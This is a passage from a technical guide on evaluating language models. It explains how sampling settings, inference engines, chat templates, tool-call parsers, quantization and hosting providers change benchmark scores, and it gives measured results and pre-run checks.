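Evaluators also apply one model's recommended settings to other models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, tested 14 models on questions whose answers change as a story unfolds. Unless they stated otherwise, they used a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.8, top-k of 20 and min-p of 0, which they describe as best practice. Qwen recommends exactly these values for Qwen3 with thinking off. The models also included gpt-oss, for which OpenAI recommends leaving both temperature and top-p at 1.0. The results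 don't show whether the settings lowered gpt-oss's scores, and whether models in a comparison should share settings is a separate question.

### Why evaluators use temperature 0

Temperature 0 became common in evaluation because the evaluator needs only one run, and a colleague with the same software should get almost the same score. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses it for these reasons, and also to keep random sampling from being mistaken for a failure to use a tool. Its 1,000 tasks test whether a model calls a tool when it needs one and then uses the result. Temperature 0 also suited older benchmarks, on which a model wrote a single letter or a few lines of working.

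Benchmarks have continued to use temperature 0 for models that reason at length. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, at temperature 0 on tasks such as counting the letters in a word. With four examples in the prompt, the scoring program could not read 3.6% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies and 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's, but it could read every reply from two of the other models. Possible causes include loops from greedy decoding and formatting mistakes, and rerunning the failed questions at the recommended temperature would help to tell them apart.

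Several developers advise against greedy decoding for reasoning models. Qwen warns that Qwen3 in thinking mode may perform worse with it and repeat itself endlessly. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1, also to prevent endless repetition.

A repetition loop sustains itself because the model tends to give a high probability to repeating a passage that has already appeared twice. Greedy decoding continues the loop as long as the next repeated token is even slightly more probable than any alternative, while sampling gives the model a chance to leave at every step. If the chance of leaving is 5% per repetition, about 8% of loops survive 50 repetitions. Long reasoning gives loops more opportunities to start.

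Greedy decoding also may not find the most probable complete answer. It takes the most probable token at each step, and a slightly more probable first token may lead to a worse solution. Sampling several answers shows how often the model gets the right one, which a single greedy answer can't show.

### What happens to scores when the temperature changes

Soni reran one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, at a temperature above 0. Under a fixed set of scoring rules, it handled 75.60% of the 750 tool-requiring tasks correctly, up from 75.47%, a difference of one task. Traces that degenerated into repetition fell from 34 to 22 per 1,000. If the traces are independent, that drop is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it, but it fits the developers' warnings. Soni limited every output to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for the long reasoning in which loops do the most harm.

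Epoch AI ran gpt-oss at high reasoning effort on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with a single implementation varied by about as much. With 198 questions, a true effect of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Pape and colleagues repeated part of their GSM8K test at a temperature of 0.7. In Ollama, with its default repetition penalty still in place, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.30% to 73.30% and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B from 61.87% to 61.70%. The differences between engines barely changed. The researchers used greedy decoding for their main runs because they wanted to compare engines, and they acknowledge that it can cause repetition in the DeepSeek model.

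On these benchmarks, moving from greedy decoding to an ordinary temperature changed average scores by about a point or less, or by too little to distinguish from noise. None of the three tests isolated the effect of top-p or included hard problems that require tens of thousands of tokens. For those problems, the support for the developers' recommended settings comes mainly from the mechanism and the developers' experience with their own models. The recommended temperature is still the better default for a reasoning model, because a loop can turn a solvable problem into a failure and the measured loss from sampling is small. Greedy decoding is usually fine for short answers from a model that doesn't reason at length.

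Sampling does require more runs. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. Averaging eight runs would reduce the standard deviation calculated earlier for GPQA-Diamond from 3.1 points to 1.1. An evaluator who can do only one run may prefer greedy decoding, but its unchanging score can seem more precise than it is. A small change to the prompt's wording could change the model's responses to many of the questions.

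### When loops continue at the recommended temperature

A nonzero temperature doesn't prevent every loop. In *Gemma4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model looped while thinking at a temperature of 0.85 with the repetition penalty off. Another user suspected the model's 4-bit weights and suggested lowering the temperature to 0.7. The first user then changed the penalty and said the new configuration worked well.

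This is one person's experience, but it is a reasonable argument for keeping the penalty available. For a benchmark, the penalty should be the last remedy to try. A 64-token window penalises a number repeated from the previous line of working, but it may miss a loop that repeats a 200-token passage, because the last use of a distinctive word is outside the window when the word is due again. A wider window would catch the loop, but it would also penalise every number and variable name from further back.

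If a model gets stuck in repetitive loops, an evaluator should first set all the recommended sampling values and then try higher-precision weights. If loops remain, the evaluator can add a presence penalty. Qwen suggests a value between 0 and 2 for Qwen3 but warns that high values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. Any penalty should apply to the whole benchmark, because using it only on the questions that looped would give the model a second attempt at questions it had failed. The evaluator should also run the benchmark without the penalty and report both scores.

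### Setting the values and checking them

The simplest protection against unexpected defaults is to send every parameter, including those that the evaluator wants to switch off:

| Parameter | Value that switches it off |
|---|---|
| Top-p | 1.0 |
| Top-k | 0 or −1, depending on the engine |
| Min-p | 0 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.0 |
| Presence and frequency penalties | 0 |

Ollama and llama.cpp call the repetition penalty `repeat_penalty`, while vLLM calls it `repetition_penalty`. OpenAI's API format has no field for repetition penalty, top-k or min-p. vLLM accepts them as extra fields, but another server may silently ignore fields it doesn't recognise. With Ollama, an evaluator can avoid this by setting the values in a Modelfile, as with the context window.

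An evaluator can check whether the server applies the repetition penalty by asking the model to copy a short program or a list of repeated numbers, using greedy decoding. The evaluator sends the request once with the penalty omitted, once at the neutral value of 1.0 and once at an extreme value such as 2.0. The copy at 2.0 should contain obvious mistakes, and if it doesn't, the server is probably ignoring the field. If it does, and the copy with the penalty omitted differs from the one at 1.0, the server's default is probably not neutral. Repeating each request a few times helps distinguish these effects from the small variations that remain even with greedy decoding.

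Temperature is easier to check. The evaluator asks the model for a random number between 1 and 1,000, twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times at 1.0. The answers at 0 should be nearly identical, and those at 1.0 should vary. If both sets vary equally, the server is not applying the requested temperature. If neither varies, the server may be using a top-k of 1.

The type of wrong answer can also suggest which setting is at fault. A bad repetition penalty tends to produce copying errors, such as a correct intermediate result that changes on the next line or a variable that gets a new name halfway through a function. Looping answers suggest greedy decoding. The evaluator can test either diagnosis by rerunning the affected questions with only that setting changed. After correcting the setting, the evaluator needs to rerun the whole benchmark, because the old value may also have changed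 answers that looked normal.

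## Checking the server software: templates, tool calls, precision and engine

The same weights can score differently on different inference engines, even with the context window, output limit and sampling parameters fixed. The largest differences researchers have traced came mostly from wrong defaults, such as an extra token at the start of the prompt. Numerical drift usually has a smaller effect but is harder to remove.

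### The same weights on five engines

Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, using Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. Every run used 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and a single NVIDIA H100 graphics card, and handled one request at a time. They applied each model's chat template themselves and sent the engines the finished text, so that no engine could format the messages differently.

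For each model and benchmark, the table shows the gap in points between the highest and lowest of the six scores. SimpleQA Verified contains short factual questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
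| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The largest gap is on GSM8K, where the DeepSeek model scored 61.87% on Ollama and 78.47% on the reference. Ollama had the lowest score in each of the three largest gaps. The other seventeen gaps are all below 6 points, and the median of all twenty is 3.3. Each GPQA-Diamond question counts for half a point, so a 3.5-point gap on that benchmark is a difference of only seven questions.

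The five models ranked as they did on the reference in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA-Diamond, where the DeepSeek model finished one question ahead of Qwen3 4B instead of five behind. The models in this study mostly had widely separated scores, though. Leaderboards often have several models within a point or two of each other, so a change of engine could reorder them more easily. The engine can also change the gap between two models without changing their order. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B led the DeepSeek model by 5.8 points on the reference and by 12.4 on Ollama.

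No engine was consistently best. Transformers had the best average rank but scored highest outright in only 7 of the 20 combinations, and Ollama had the best average rank for Qwen3 30B. Evaluators therefore can't rely on any engine to show a model's full ability, and should choose one before seeing any scores. Using Transformers for everything would be slow. With Qwen3 Thinking 30B, it generated about 13 tokens per second, compared with 152 on SGLang, so a 10,000-token answer would take about 13 minutes instead of just over one.

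### Start tokens and chat templates

Many models expect a special token at the start of the sequence. The chat template normally includes it, but some engines add one as well. In the five-engine experiment, Ollama added a start token even with its `raw` option on, which should leave the prompt unchanged. LMDeploy also added one for the DeepSeek model. The templated prompts already contained the token, so they began with two.

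Pape and colleagues removed the extra token and ran the benchmarks again:

| Engine and model | Benchmark | With the extra token | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 74.30% | 82.64% | +8.34 |
| Ollama, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 61.87% | 69.22% | +7.35 |
| LMDeploy, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 73.54% | 78.24% | +4.70 |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA-Diamond | 22.22% | 26.77% | +4.55 |
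| Ollama, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GPQA-Diamond | 27.27% | 29.29% | +2.02 |
| LMDeploy, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | GPQA-Diamond | 35.86% | 35.86% | 0 |

With one extra start token, Llama 3.1 8B solved 110 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. The model probably never saw two start tokens in a row during training. On LMDeploy, removing the extra one brought the DeepSeek model to within a quarter of a point of the reference. On Ollama, the repetition penalty described in the previous section also lowered that model's score. The gains from the two corrections, tested separately, add up to 19 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so the two faults probably damaged some of the same answers.

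Qwen3 4B's score didn't drop because its template doesn't use a start token. The same engine default can therefore lower one open-weight model's score by 8 points and leave another's unchanged.

An evaluator's own script can also duplicate the start token. If the script uses Transformers to turn the messages into text and then tokenizes that text separately, the tokenizer may add a second start token. Setting `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenizing prevents this.

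Other template faults come from using the wrong template or none. A generic template may have no place for tool descriptions, so they never reach the model. If the harness sends its questions to the server's text-completion endpoint instead of its chat endpoint, the server usually applies no template.

A correct template can also clash with the scoring method. Some harnesses don't ask the model to write an answer. They compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and take the highest. Verma tried both methods with Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

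| Prompt and scoring method | Score |
|---|---|
| Chat template, model writes its answer, no examples | 77.20% |
| Chat template, model writes its answer, five examples | 75.20% |
| Plain text, letter probabilities, five examples | 75.80% |
| Chat template, letter probabilities | 21.10% |

The last score is below the 25% that guessing would give. After a chat template, the model may begin its reply with something other than an answer letter, and the harness then compares four unlikely tokens. The loss varies by model. In repeats with other model families, the gap between the score for written answers and the score from letter probabilities after a template was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. This kind of error mainly affects open-weight models, because many proprietary APIs don't return the probabilities required for letter scoring.

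### When the server refuses a tool call

The server handles tool calls in two steps. A harness that offers tools sends a `tools` list with each tool's name, description and parameters, and the server uses the chat template to write this list into the prompt as text. The model then writes its call as text, which a *tool-call parser* in the server must recognise and convert into a structured field that the harness can act on. Call formats differ between model families, so the parser has to match the model. If either step fails, the harness receives no usable call, even if the model chose the right tool.

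Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, set out to measure how often small models produce a valid tool call. They ran nine local models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, in Ollama 0.30.8 and gave each one eight attempts at a coding task that needs several calls. Ollama rejected every request for Phi-3-mini and two sizes of Gemma 3 with error 400 and the message "does not support tools". Before a model runs, Ollama decides whether it supports tools by checking a flag in Ollama's own template for that model.

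After its retries failed, the harness saved the error message "Failed to get response after multiple retries" as the model's response. Counting the tool calls in the saved conversations would therefore give 0% for all three models, although none of them had processed the prompt.

Tang and Zheng then dropped the `tools` list, described the tools in the prompt text, and looked for calls in the replies. Phi-3-mini and the smaller Gemma 3 now averaged 38% valid calls, and Gemma 3 4B reached 100%. The 100% figure is inflated because it excludes about half of the model's turns, which produced no response.

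The researchers also sent the same kind of request to three other servers. Ollama and llama.cpp ran identical weight files. vLLM and SGLang ran only two of the models, using the original weights.

| Server | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 3 270M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama 0.30.8 | Call returned as text | Structured call | Rejected | Rejected |
| llama.cpp | Call returned as text | Structured call | Text reply | Text reply |
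| vLLM, default launch | Rejected | Not tested | Rejected | Not tested |
| SGLang, default launch | Text reply | Not tested | Text reply | Not tested |

By default, vLLM rejects requests with automatic tool choice for any model. The evaluator has to start it with `--enable-auto-tool-choice` and name a parser with `--tool-call-parser`. SGLang accepts these requests without a parser but leaves any call as plain text. Naming a parser doesn't guarantee structured calls. Tang and Zheng started vLLM with the `hermes` parser, and it accepted their requests but returned none. The Qwen model had written its call inside a JSON block that the parser didn't extract, which a different parser might fix. Phi-3 had answered in prose, so there was no call to extract.

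No single way of presenting the tools suited every model. The next table shows the share of valid calls, averaged over the eight attempts, for two models that Ollama accepted:

| How the model learned about the tools | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| `tools` list only | 23% | 60% |
| `tools` list plus a description in the prompt | 82% | 82% |
| Description in the prompt only | 84% | 44% |

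Llama 3.2 returns structured calls when it gets the list, but it loses that advantage when the harness relies on text alone. An evaluator who chose the text-only method because it works on every server would conclude that Qwen is far better at calling tools. The two models tie when they get both the list and the description.

These percentages are rough. With eight attempts per model, the 95% interval for the smallest Qwen model runs from 9% to 59%. Its average is also 34% if each attempt counts equally but 85% if each turn does, because one attempt consisted of 41 turns of repeated valid calls. The evidence about how servers handle requests is much stronger, because the same models had the same rejections on a second coding task and on HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark.

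Constrained decoding permits only tokens that fit the format of a valid tool call. With it, all nine local models produced a valid call in eight out of eight single-step trials. But if a model must call a tool on every turn, it has no way to finish a full task. The smallest Qwen model reached 869 turns before Tang and Zheng stopped it.

The developer of a proprietary model supplies the parser. Tang and Zheng note that a hosted service could still reject a request or return a call that the client can't read, but they didn't test any hosted services for either problem.

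### How many bits each weight has

Developers usually release open-weight models with 16 bits per weight, in BF16 or FP16 format. Operators can quantize the weights to save memory, for example to four bits, as they can with the key-value cache. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group. If the weights in one group lie between −0.8 and 0.7, sixteen evenly spaced values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Every layer adds small errors like this.

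Some tools supply quantized weights by default. Ollama, for example, supplied the 4-bit format Q4_K_M for the models that Tang and Zheng downloaded. An evaluator who requests a model by name without specifying a precision may unknowingly test a compressed copy.

An early test seemed to show that quantization substantially lowers scores. In November 2024, aider's developer, Paul Gauthier, ran several copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 coding model through aider's code-editing benchmark. The original BF16 weights scored 71.4%, as Willison reported in *Quantization matters*. Ollama's 16-bit copy, a 66 GB download, scored the same, while Ollama's 20 GB Q4_K_M copy scored 53.4%.

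The equal scores at 16 bits suggest that Ollama itself did not lower the score in that run. If the 4-bit run had the same settings, quantization would account for the whole loss of 18 points. But Willison gives neither the context window nor the sampling parameters for any of the three runs. At the time, Ollama's small default window could truncate aider's conversations without warning, and a smaller window in the 4-bit run could alone have caused a loss this large. The result is a good reason to test a quantized copy, but not a reliable estimate of how much 4-bit quantization lowers the score.

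A later comparison with tighter controls found much smaller effects. Verma ran two models at 16 bits and then in AWQ, a 4-bit method that uses sample text to find the most important weights and protect them. For each model, the engine stayed the same:

| Model | Benchmark | 16-bit | 4-bit AWQ | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU | 76.90% | 76.20% | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 94.31% | 94.92% | +0.61 |
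| Qwen3-14B | HumanEval | 87.80% | 84.76% | −3.04 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 51.0% | 55.9% | +4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 50.3% | 52.8% | +2.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HumanEval | 34.2% | 37.2% | +3.0 |

The loss on HumanEval is five problems out of 164, but Mistral-7B gained five on the same benchmark, so the loss may not mean that code suffers more than arithmetic from small errors in the weights. Rounding the weights is unlikely to make a model better at everything, so the Mistral gains help measure how much these scores can move for other reasons. Verma regards the gains as noise. AWQ and Q4_K_M are different methods, so the table can't show what aider's copy should have scored.

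In other tests, quantized copies have outscored the original. The blogger edmcman (2026), in *auto-bench*, found that many mid-range quantizations of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model beat the original weights in a coding agent, while the smallest and largest did worse. In a later post, edmcman tested the 35-billion-parameter version on 500 coding tasks. A copy at about 5 bits solved 38.8%, and the BF16 copy in the same file format solved 36.2%. Chance could easily produce this 13-task difference. Speed may also have helped the quantized copies, which timed out far less often than the BF16 copy, which ran out of time on 275 tasks.

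The same BF16 copy scored 9.8 points lower than a vLLM run of the model, nearly four times the gap between the two precisions. An evaluator who checks only precision could miss a larger difference in the server.

A common shortcut for checking a quantized model is to measure how far its next-token probabilities have moved from the original's, using a statistic called KL divergence. In edmcman's tests, KL divergence didn't reliably predict how well the agent performed, so running the task is a better test.

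A comparison with a proprietary model is fairest when the open model runs at the precision in which its developer released the weights. If that version doesn't fit in memory, the evaluator should label the score as the quantized copy's and, if possible, rent a larger machine to run both copies on a sample of the same tasks. Endless loops are one sign of a bad quantization, and edmcman dropped most formats from later tests because the bad ones kept getting stuck. Some hosting companies also serve models at 4 bits, which the next section covers.

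### Why temperature 0 still gives varying text

Greedy answers can still vary because engines round their arithmetic, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 then rounds to 101.

An engine makes billions of such additions for every token, and it orders them for speed. The order can depend on the number of simultaneous requests, the version of the attention calculation the engine uses, and *prefix caching*, in which the engine keeps the keys and values for text that several prompts share, such as few-shot examples, and reuses them.

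In 2026, Verma measured how often such differences change the answers on GSM8K with greedy decoding, changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Model | Answers with different text | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, repeated run | Qwen3-8B | 0.86% | Not reported |
| Attention software, FlashAttention to FlashInfer | Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 90.2% to 92.6% |
| Prefix caching, off to on | Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | −0.10 points |
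| Prefix caching, off to on | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | +0.90 points |

Prefix caching changed the text of nearly half the answers but had almost no effect on the average score. Some answers changed from right to wrong (about 1.5% for Qwen3-8B), but nearly as many changed from wrong to right. Switching attention software raised the score by six questions out of 256 in a single comparison, a gain too small to show that one version is better.

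The effect of batch size was less regular. In one test, Qwen3-8B's output changed from the 58th token onward when Verma sent eight copies of a prompt instead of one, but batches of 32 and 128 changed nothing. Later repeats with that model produced the same text every time. gpt-oss-20b was more sensitive, producing an average of 3.8 different texts across the five batch conditions. Pape and colleagues found only small changes in GSM8K scores when they raised the batch size from one to four.

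Shifts can be larger on a short, hard benchmark. When the same researchers turned off prefix caching in Ollama, the DeepSeek model answered seven more GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, a gain of 3.54 points. With the same change in llama.cpp, it answered one fewer correctly. None of the numerical optimisations they tested consistently helped or hurt scores, unlike the extra start token.

An evaluator can remove some of this variation, but the benchmark will run more slowly. Engines normally record a sequence of graphics-card operations and replay it as a unit, called a CUDA graph. Running the operations individually, known as eager execution, reduced throughput by 38% in Verma's test with Qwen3-8B, so a ten-hour benchmark would take about sixteen hours. Turning off prefix caching can slow a benchmark much more when prompts share a long opening. In a test with 40 queries that shared about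 3,000 tokens, each query took 5.4 to 8.3 times as long without the cache. Neither change guarantees identical text. Batch-invariant operations, which are designed to give the same result for any batch size, address another source of variation, but Verma didn't measure their effect on speed.

Making outputs exactly repeatable is worth the extra time when an evaluator needs to trace a fault token by token. For an ordinary score, running more questions or more repeats is a better use of that time. The evaluator should also keep the engine's optimisation settings the same throughout a comparison.

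### Five checks before the run

These checks take little time compared with a full benchmark. The order matters because a template fault can also spoil a tool call or a reproduced score.

1. **Compare the prompt tokens.** Compare the server's prompt-token count with the one saved when choosing the context window. A difference of exactly one may be a duplicated start token. If the server can return the token numbers themselves, check that the start token appears once and that the prompt ends with the mark that opens the reply. For a reasoning model, check that the thinking switch has changed the prompt as intended.

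2. **Make one tool call.** Offer a single simple tool, such as one that returns the weather in a city, and ask a question that requires it. The reply should contain a structured call with the right name and arguments. An error means that the server refused the request, and a call in plain text points to a missing or unsuitable parser. Only when the request succeeds and the raw text contains no call is the model the likely cause. Then return a made-up result and see whether the model uses it, since a template can handle the call correctly and still lose the result. The harness should record refused and empty requests separately from replies without a call.

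3. **Confirm the precision.** In Ollama, `ollama show` lists the quantization, and vLLM prints the data type in its start-up log. The size of the weight files is a useful cross-check:

   bits per weight ≈ 8 × file size in GB / parameters in billions

For the two Ollama copies in aider's test, this gives 16.5 and 5 bits. The result for a "4-bit" file is normally a little above 4, because the scales take up space and some weights are stored with more bits.

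4. **Fix the engine version.** Record the exact version, the launch command and the graphics card, and don't upgrade in the middle of a comparison. Ollama's old repetition penalty and its refusals of tool requests both belong to particular releases, and a newer one may behave differently. A container image preserves the software more reliably than a written list. After any upgrade, repeat the first two checks.

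5. **Reproduce a known score.** Choose a published result for the same model that comes with its prompt and settings, and run that benchmark first. On GSM8K, with a score around 93%, two independent runs should seldom differ by more than two points, so the 8-point loss from the extra start token would be obvious. GPQA-Diamond is too short to reveal anything but a large fault in one run.

If the score doesn't match, the evaluator should first re-score the saved answers with a different extraction rule, which needs no new run. Verma scored one set of Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K with three rules and got 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. If the scoring is sound, the evaluator should next run about a hundred of the same questions, as identical tokens, through the Transformers library. A clearly higher score there suggests that the engine is the cause. If both scores are equally low, the cause is more likely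 to be the prompt, the weight files or a setting that the published result leaves out.

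## Choosing a hosted endpoint, and what proprietary APIs fix or hide

The checks in the previous section assume that the evaluator runs the server, but many open-weight models are too large for that. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models and the services that host them, runs one copy of the open-weight GLM-5.3 on eight NVIDIA B200 data-centre cards, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. Most evaluators instead pay a hosting company per token. The host then chooses the engine, template, precision and limits, and the evaluator sees only the replies.

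Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that a hosted open-weight model is a service specific to one provider, with its own context capacity, protocol behaviour and reliability, which can all change over time. Evaluators have known for more than a year that these differences between providers affect scores. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, described surprising differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics contest, even after averaging 32 runs for each.

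### How many endpoints fall short

The broadest recent measurement is Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which covers 103 endpoints for six open-weight models. For each model, the company runs its own reference deployment on the official weights and gives it the same three tests as every endpoint:

| Test | What it measures | Questions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-500 | Tool calls, including tasks with several turns | 500 | 3 |
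| HLE-250 | Hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written academic benchmark | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning over documents of about 100,000 tokens | 25 | 25 |

The index divides an endpoint's score on each test by the reference's score and averages the three ratios, so 100 means the endpoint matches the reference. An endpoint counts as below the reference only if its whole 95% confidence interval is under 100. Every endpoint runs at its highest reasoning setting, output limit and context window, so an evaluator can't recover the lost accuracy by asking for more tokens.

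The tests ran between 8 October and 4 November 2026:

| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |
| Total | 103 | 24 | |

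If every endpoint had matched its reference exactly, two or three would still have fallen below it by chance, so most of the 24 shortfalls are real. The other 79 endpoints may still lose some accuracy. The interval around the index averages about ±4 points, so an endpoint that loses 3% of a model's accuracy would usually pass.

A single index number can also hide a severe fault. One GLM-5.3 endpoint scored 7.6% on HLE-250, where the reference scored 63.6%. Even if it matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would still be about 71. The lowest Muse Spark Open endpoint has an index of 93.4, but its tool-calling score was about 15% below the reference's, while its other scores were only slightly lower. An evaluator should therefore check an endpoint's score on the individual test closest to the planned benchmark.

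### What the weak endpoints did

Artificial Analysis traced most of the shortfalls to four causes: low output caps, less reasoning at the same requested setting, mishandled tool calls, and timeouts or interrupted streams. The measured examples show their sizes:

| Endpoint behaviour | Test | Endpoint | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, output capped at 16,384 tokens | HLE-250 | 7.6% | 63.6% |
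| GLM-5.3, output capped at 32,000 tokens | HLE-250 | 24.8% | 63.6% |
| GLM-5.3, most answers stuck in loops | HLE-250 | 19.6% | 63.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, output capped at about 32,000 tokens (two endpoints) | HLE-250 | 22.3% and 28.5% | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, about 30% fewer reasoning tokens (two endpoints) | HLE-250 | 48.4% and 48.6% | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.3, altered tool arguments (three endpoints) | BFCL-500 | 50.7% to 51.9% | 57.3% |
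| Muse Spark Open, text arguments returned as numbers (two endpoints) | BFCL-500 | 49.9% and 50.7% | 59.1% |

Output caps lowered scores by far the most, because they cut off long reasoning. A limit of 32,000 tokens would be generous on an easier benchmark, but on HLE-250 it reduced GLM-5.3's score by nearly 39 points, more than the gap between most pairs of competing models.

Shorter reasoning is harder to spot because the answers end normally and the score drops by only about seven points, but it shows up in the token counts. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in August, the lowest-scoring endpoints for two of the models produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference.

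The tool-call faults come from the host's parser. For example, if the parser passes a booking reference as a number when the tool defines it as text, the call fails even though the model chose the right tool and booking. Careful hosts can have these faults too. Artificial Analysis had to apply a parser fix to its own reference server for Muse Spark Open.

One endpoint scored below the reference on two tests for no reason that the company could observe. Endpoints with 4-bit weights (FP4) mostly scored in line with their references, even though compression is an obvious possible cause of low scores. This was true of all three FP4 endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash, which were compared with an 8-bit reference, and of the one for Muse Spark Open, which was compared with a 16-bit reference. These are only four endpoints, although the company reached the same conclusion for GLM-5.3. The official releases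 of gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash already store many of their weights in four bits, so a host that advertises FP4 for these models may be serving the original release.

### Failures that become wrong answers

In an earlier experiment, Epoch AI tested each of five open-weight models from 2025, including gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on GPQA-Diamond through a range of hosts. It averaged four runs per host and kept everything else constant. Every model's score varied between hosts. Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, so the scores reflect both the accuracy of the answers and the reliability of the host.

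Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, especially for GLM-4.6. If a host refuses 10% of the questions and refusals count as wrong answers, a model that would have scored 80% scores 72% (0.9 × 80%). Other hosts returned replies that were empty or cut off well before the output limit.

Three hosts applied a lower output limit than they advertised, even though the request specified a higher one. Some hosts also had limits that were too low for GPQA-Diamond, where gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens for some answers. Epoch AI had to exclude those hosts.

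A few requests also exceeded the harness's ten-minute timeout. At 50 tokens per second, a 32,000-token answer takes nearly eleven minutes, so a slow host can cause a model to fail the hardest questions even if the model has made no mistake.

Epoch AI tested gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models, through OpenRouter, which offers many hosts' models through one API. Bedrock never received the correct reasoning effort setting, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high. An evaluator who saw only those three scores might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help the model.

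Hosts handled the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Readers most want scores in the first weeks after a release, when hosts are still fixing bugs, so an early score for an open-weight model is worth repeating a month or two later.

### Good hosts for one model can be bad for another

OpenRouter runs its own benchmarks on the hosts it offers. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, reproduces its results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 7 September 2026, averaged over the previous 32 days. They cover GPQA-Diamond and the airline part of TAU-Bench, in which the model uses tools to serve simulated customers. These are six of the 32 hosts:

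| Host | GPQA-Diamond | TAU-Bench Airline |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (the developer) | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| SiliconFlow | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| Ionstream | 87.2% | 78.0% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| Nebius | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% |

On GPQA-Diamond, 28 hosts scored between 84.1% and 90.2%, and the other four scored between 70.5% and 75.6%. The gap between these groups is too large to be noise. Sail Research was in the low group on science questions but close to most other hosts on tool calls, so testing only one of these abilities would have been misleading.

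A host's record with one model doesn't carry over to the next. DigitalOcean had one of the worst results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but on GLM-5.3 Flash it scored 89.6% on GPQA-Diamond, ahead of that model's developer at 87.0%. Wafer had the best scores on both tests for GLM-5.3 Flash but was among the weaker hosts on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Moustafa also compared these scores with the precision each host declares. Hosts at 4 bits scored in the middle of the 8-bit group, and the three worst GPQA-Diamond scores for DeepSeek came from one 4-bit host, one 8-bit host and one that declared no precision. Filtering hosts by precision, which OpenRouter allows, would therefore have removed some good endpoints and kept some bad ones.

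In a separate test of the effort setting, Moustafa sent one prompt to 23 hosts at low, high and maximum effort, three times each. Most produced more reasoning at higher settings, but four didn't respond properly to the change. One of the four, GMICloud, scored 89.0% on GPQA-Diamond, so a good benchmark score doesn't prove that a host applies the requested effort.

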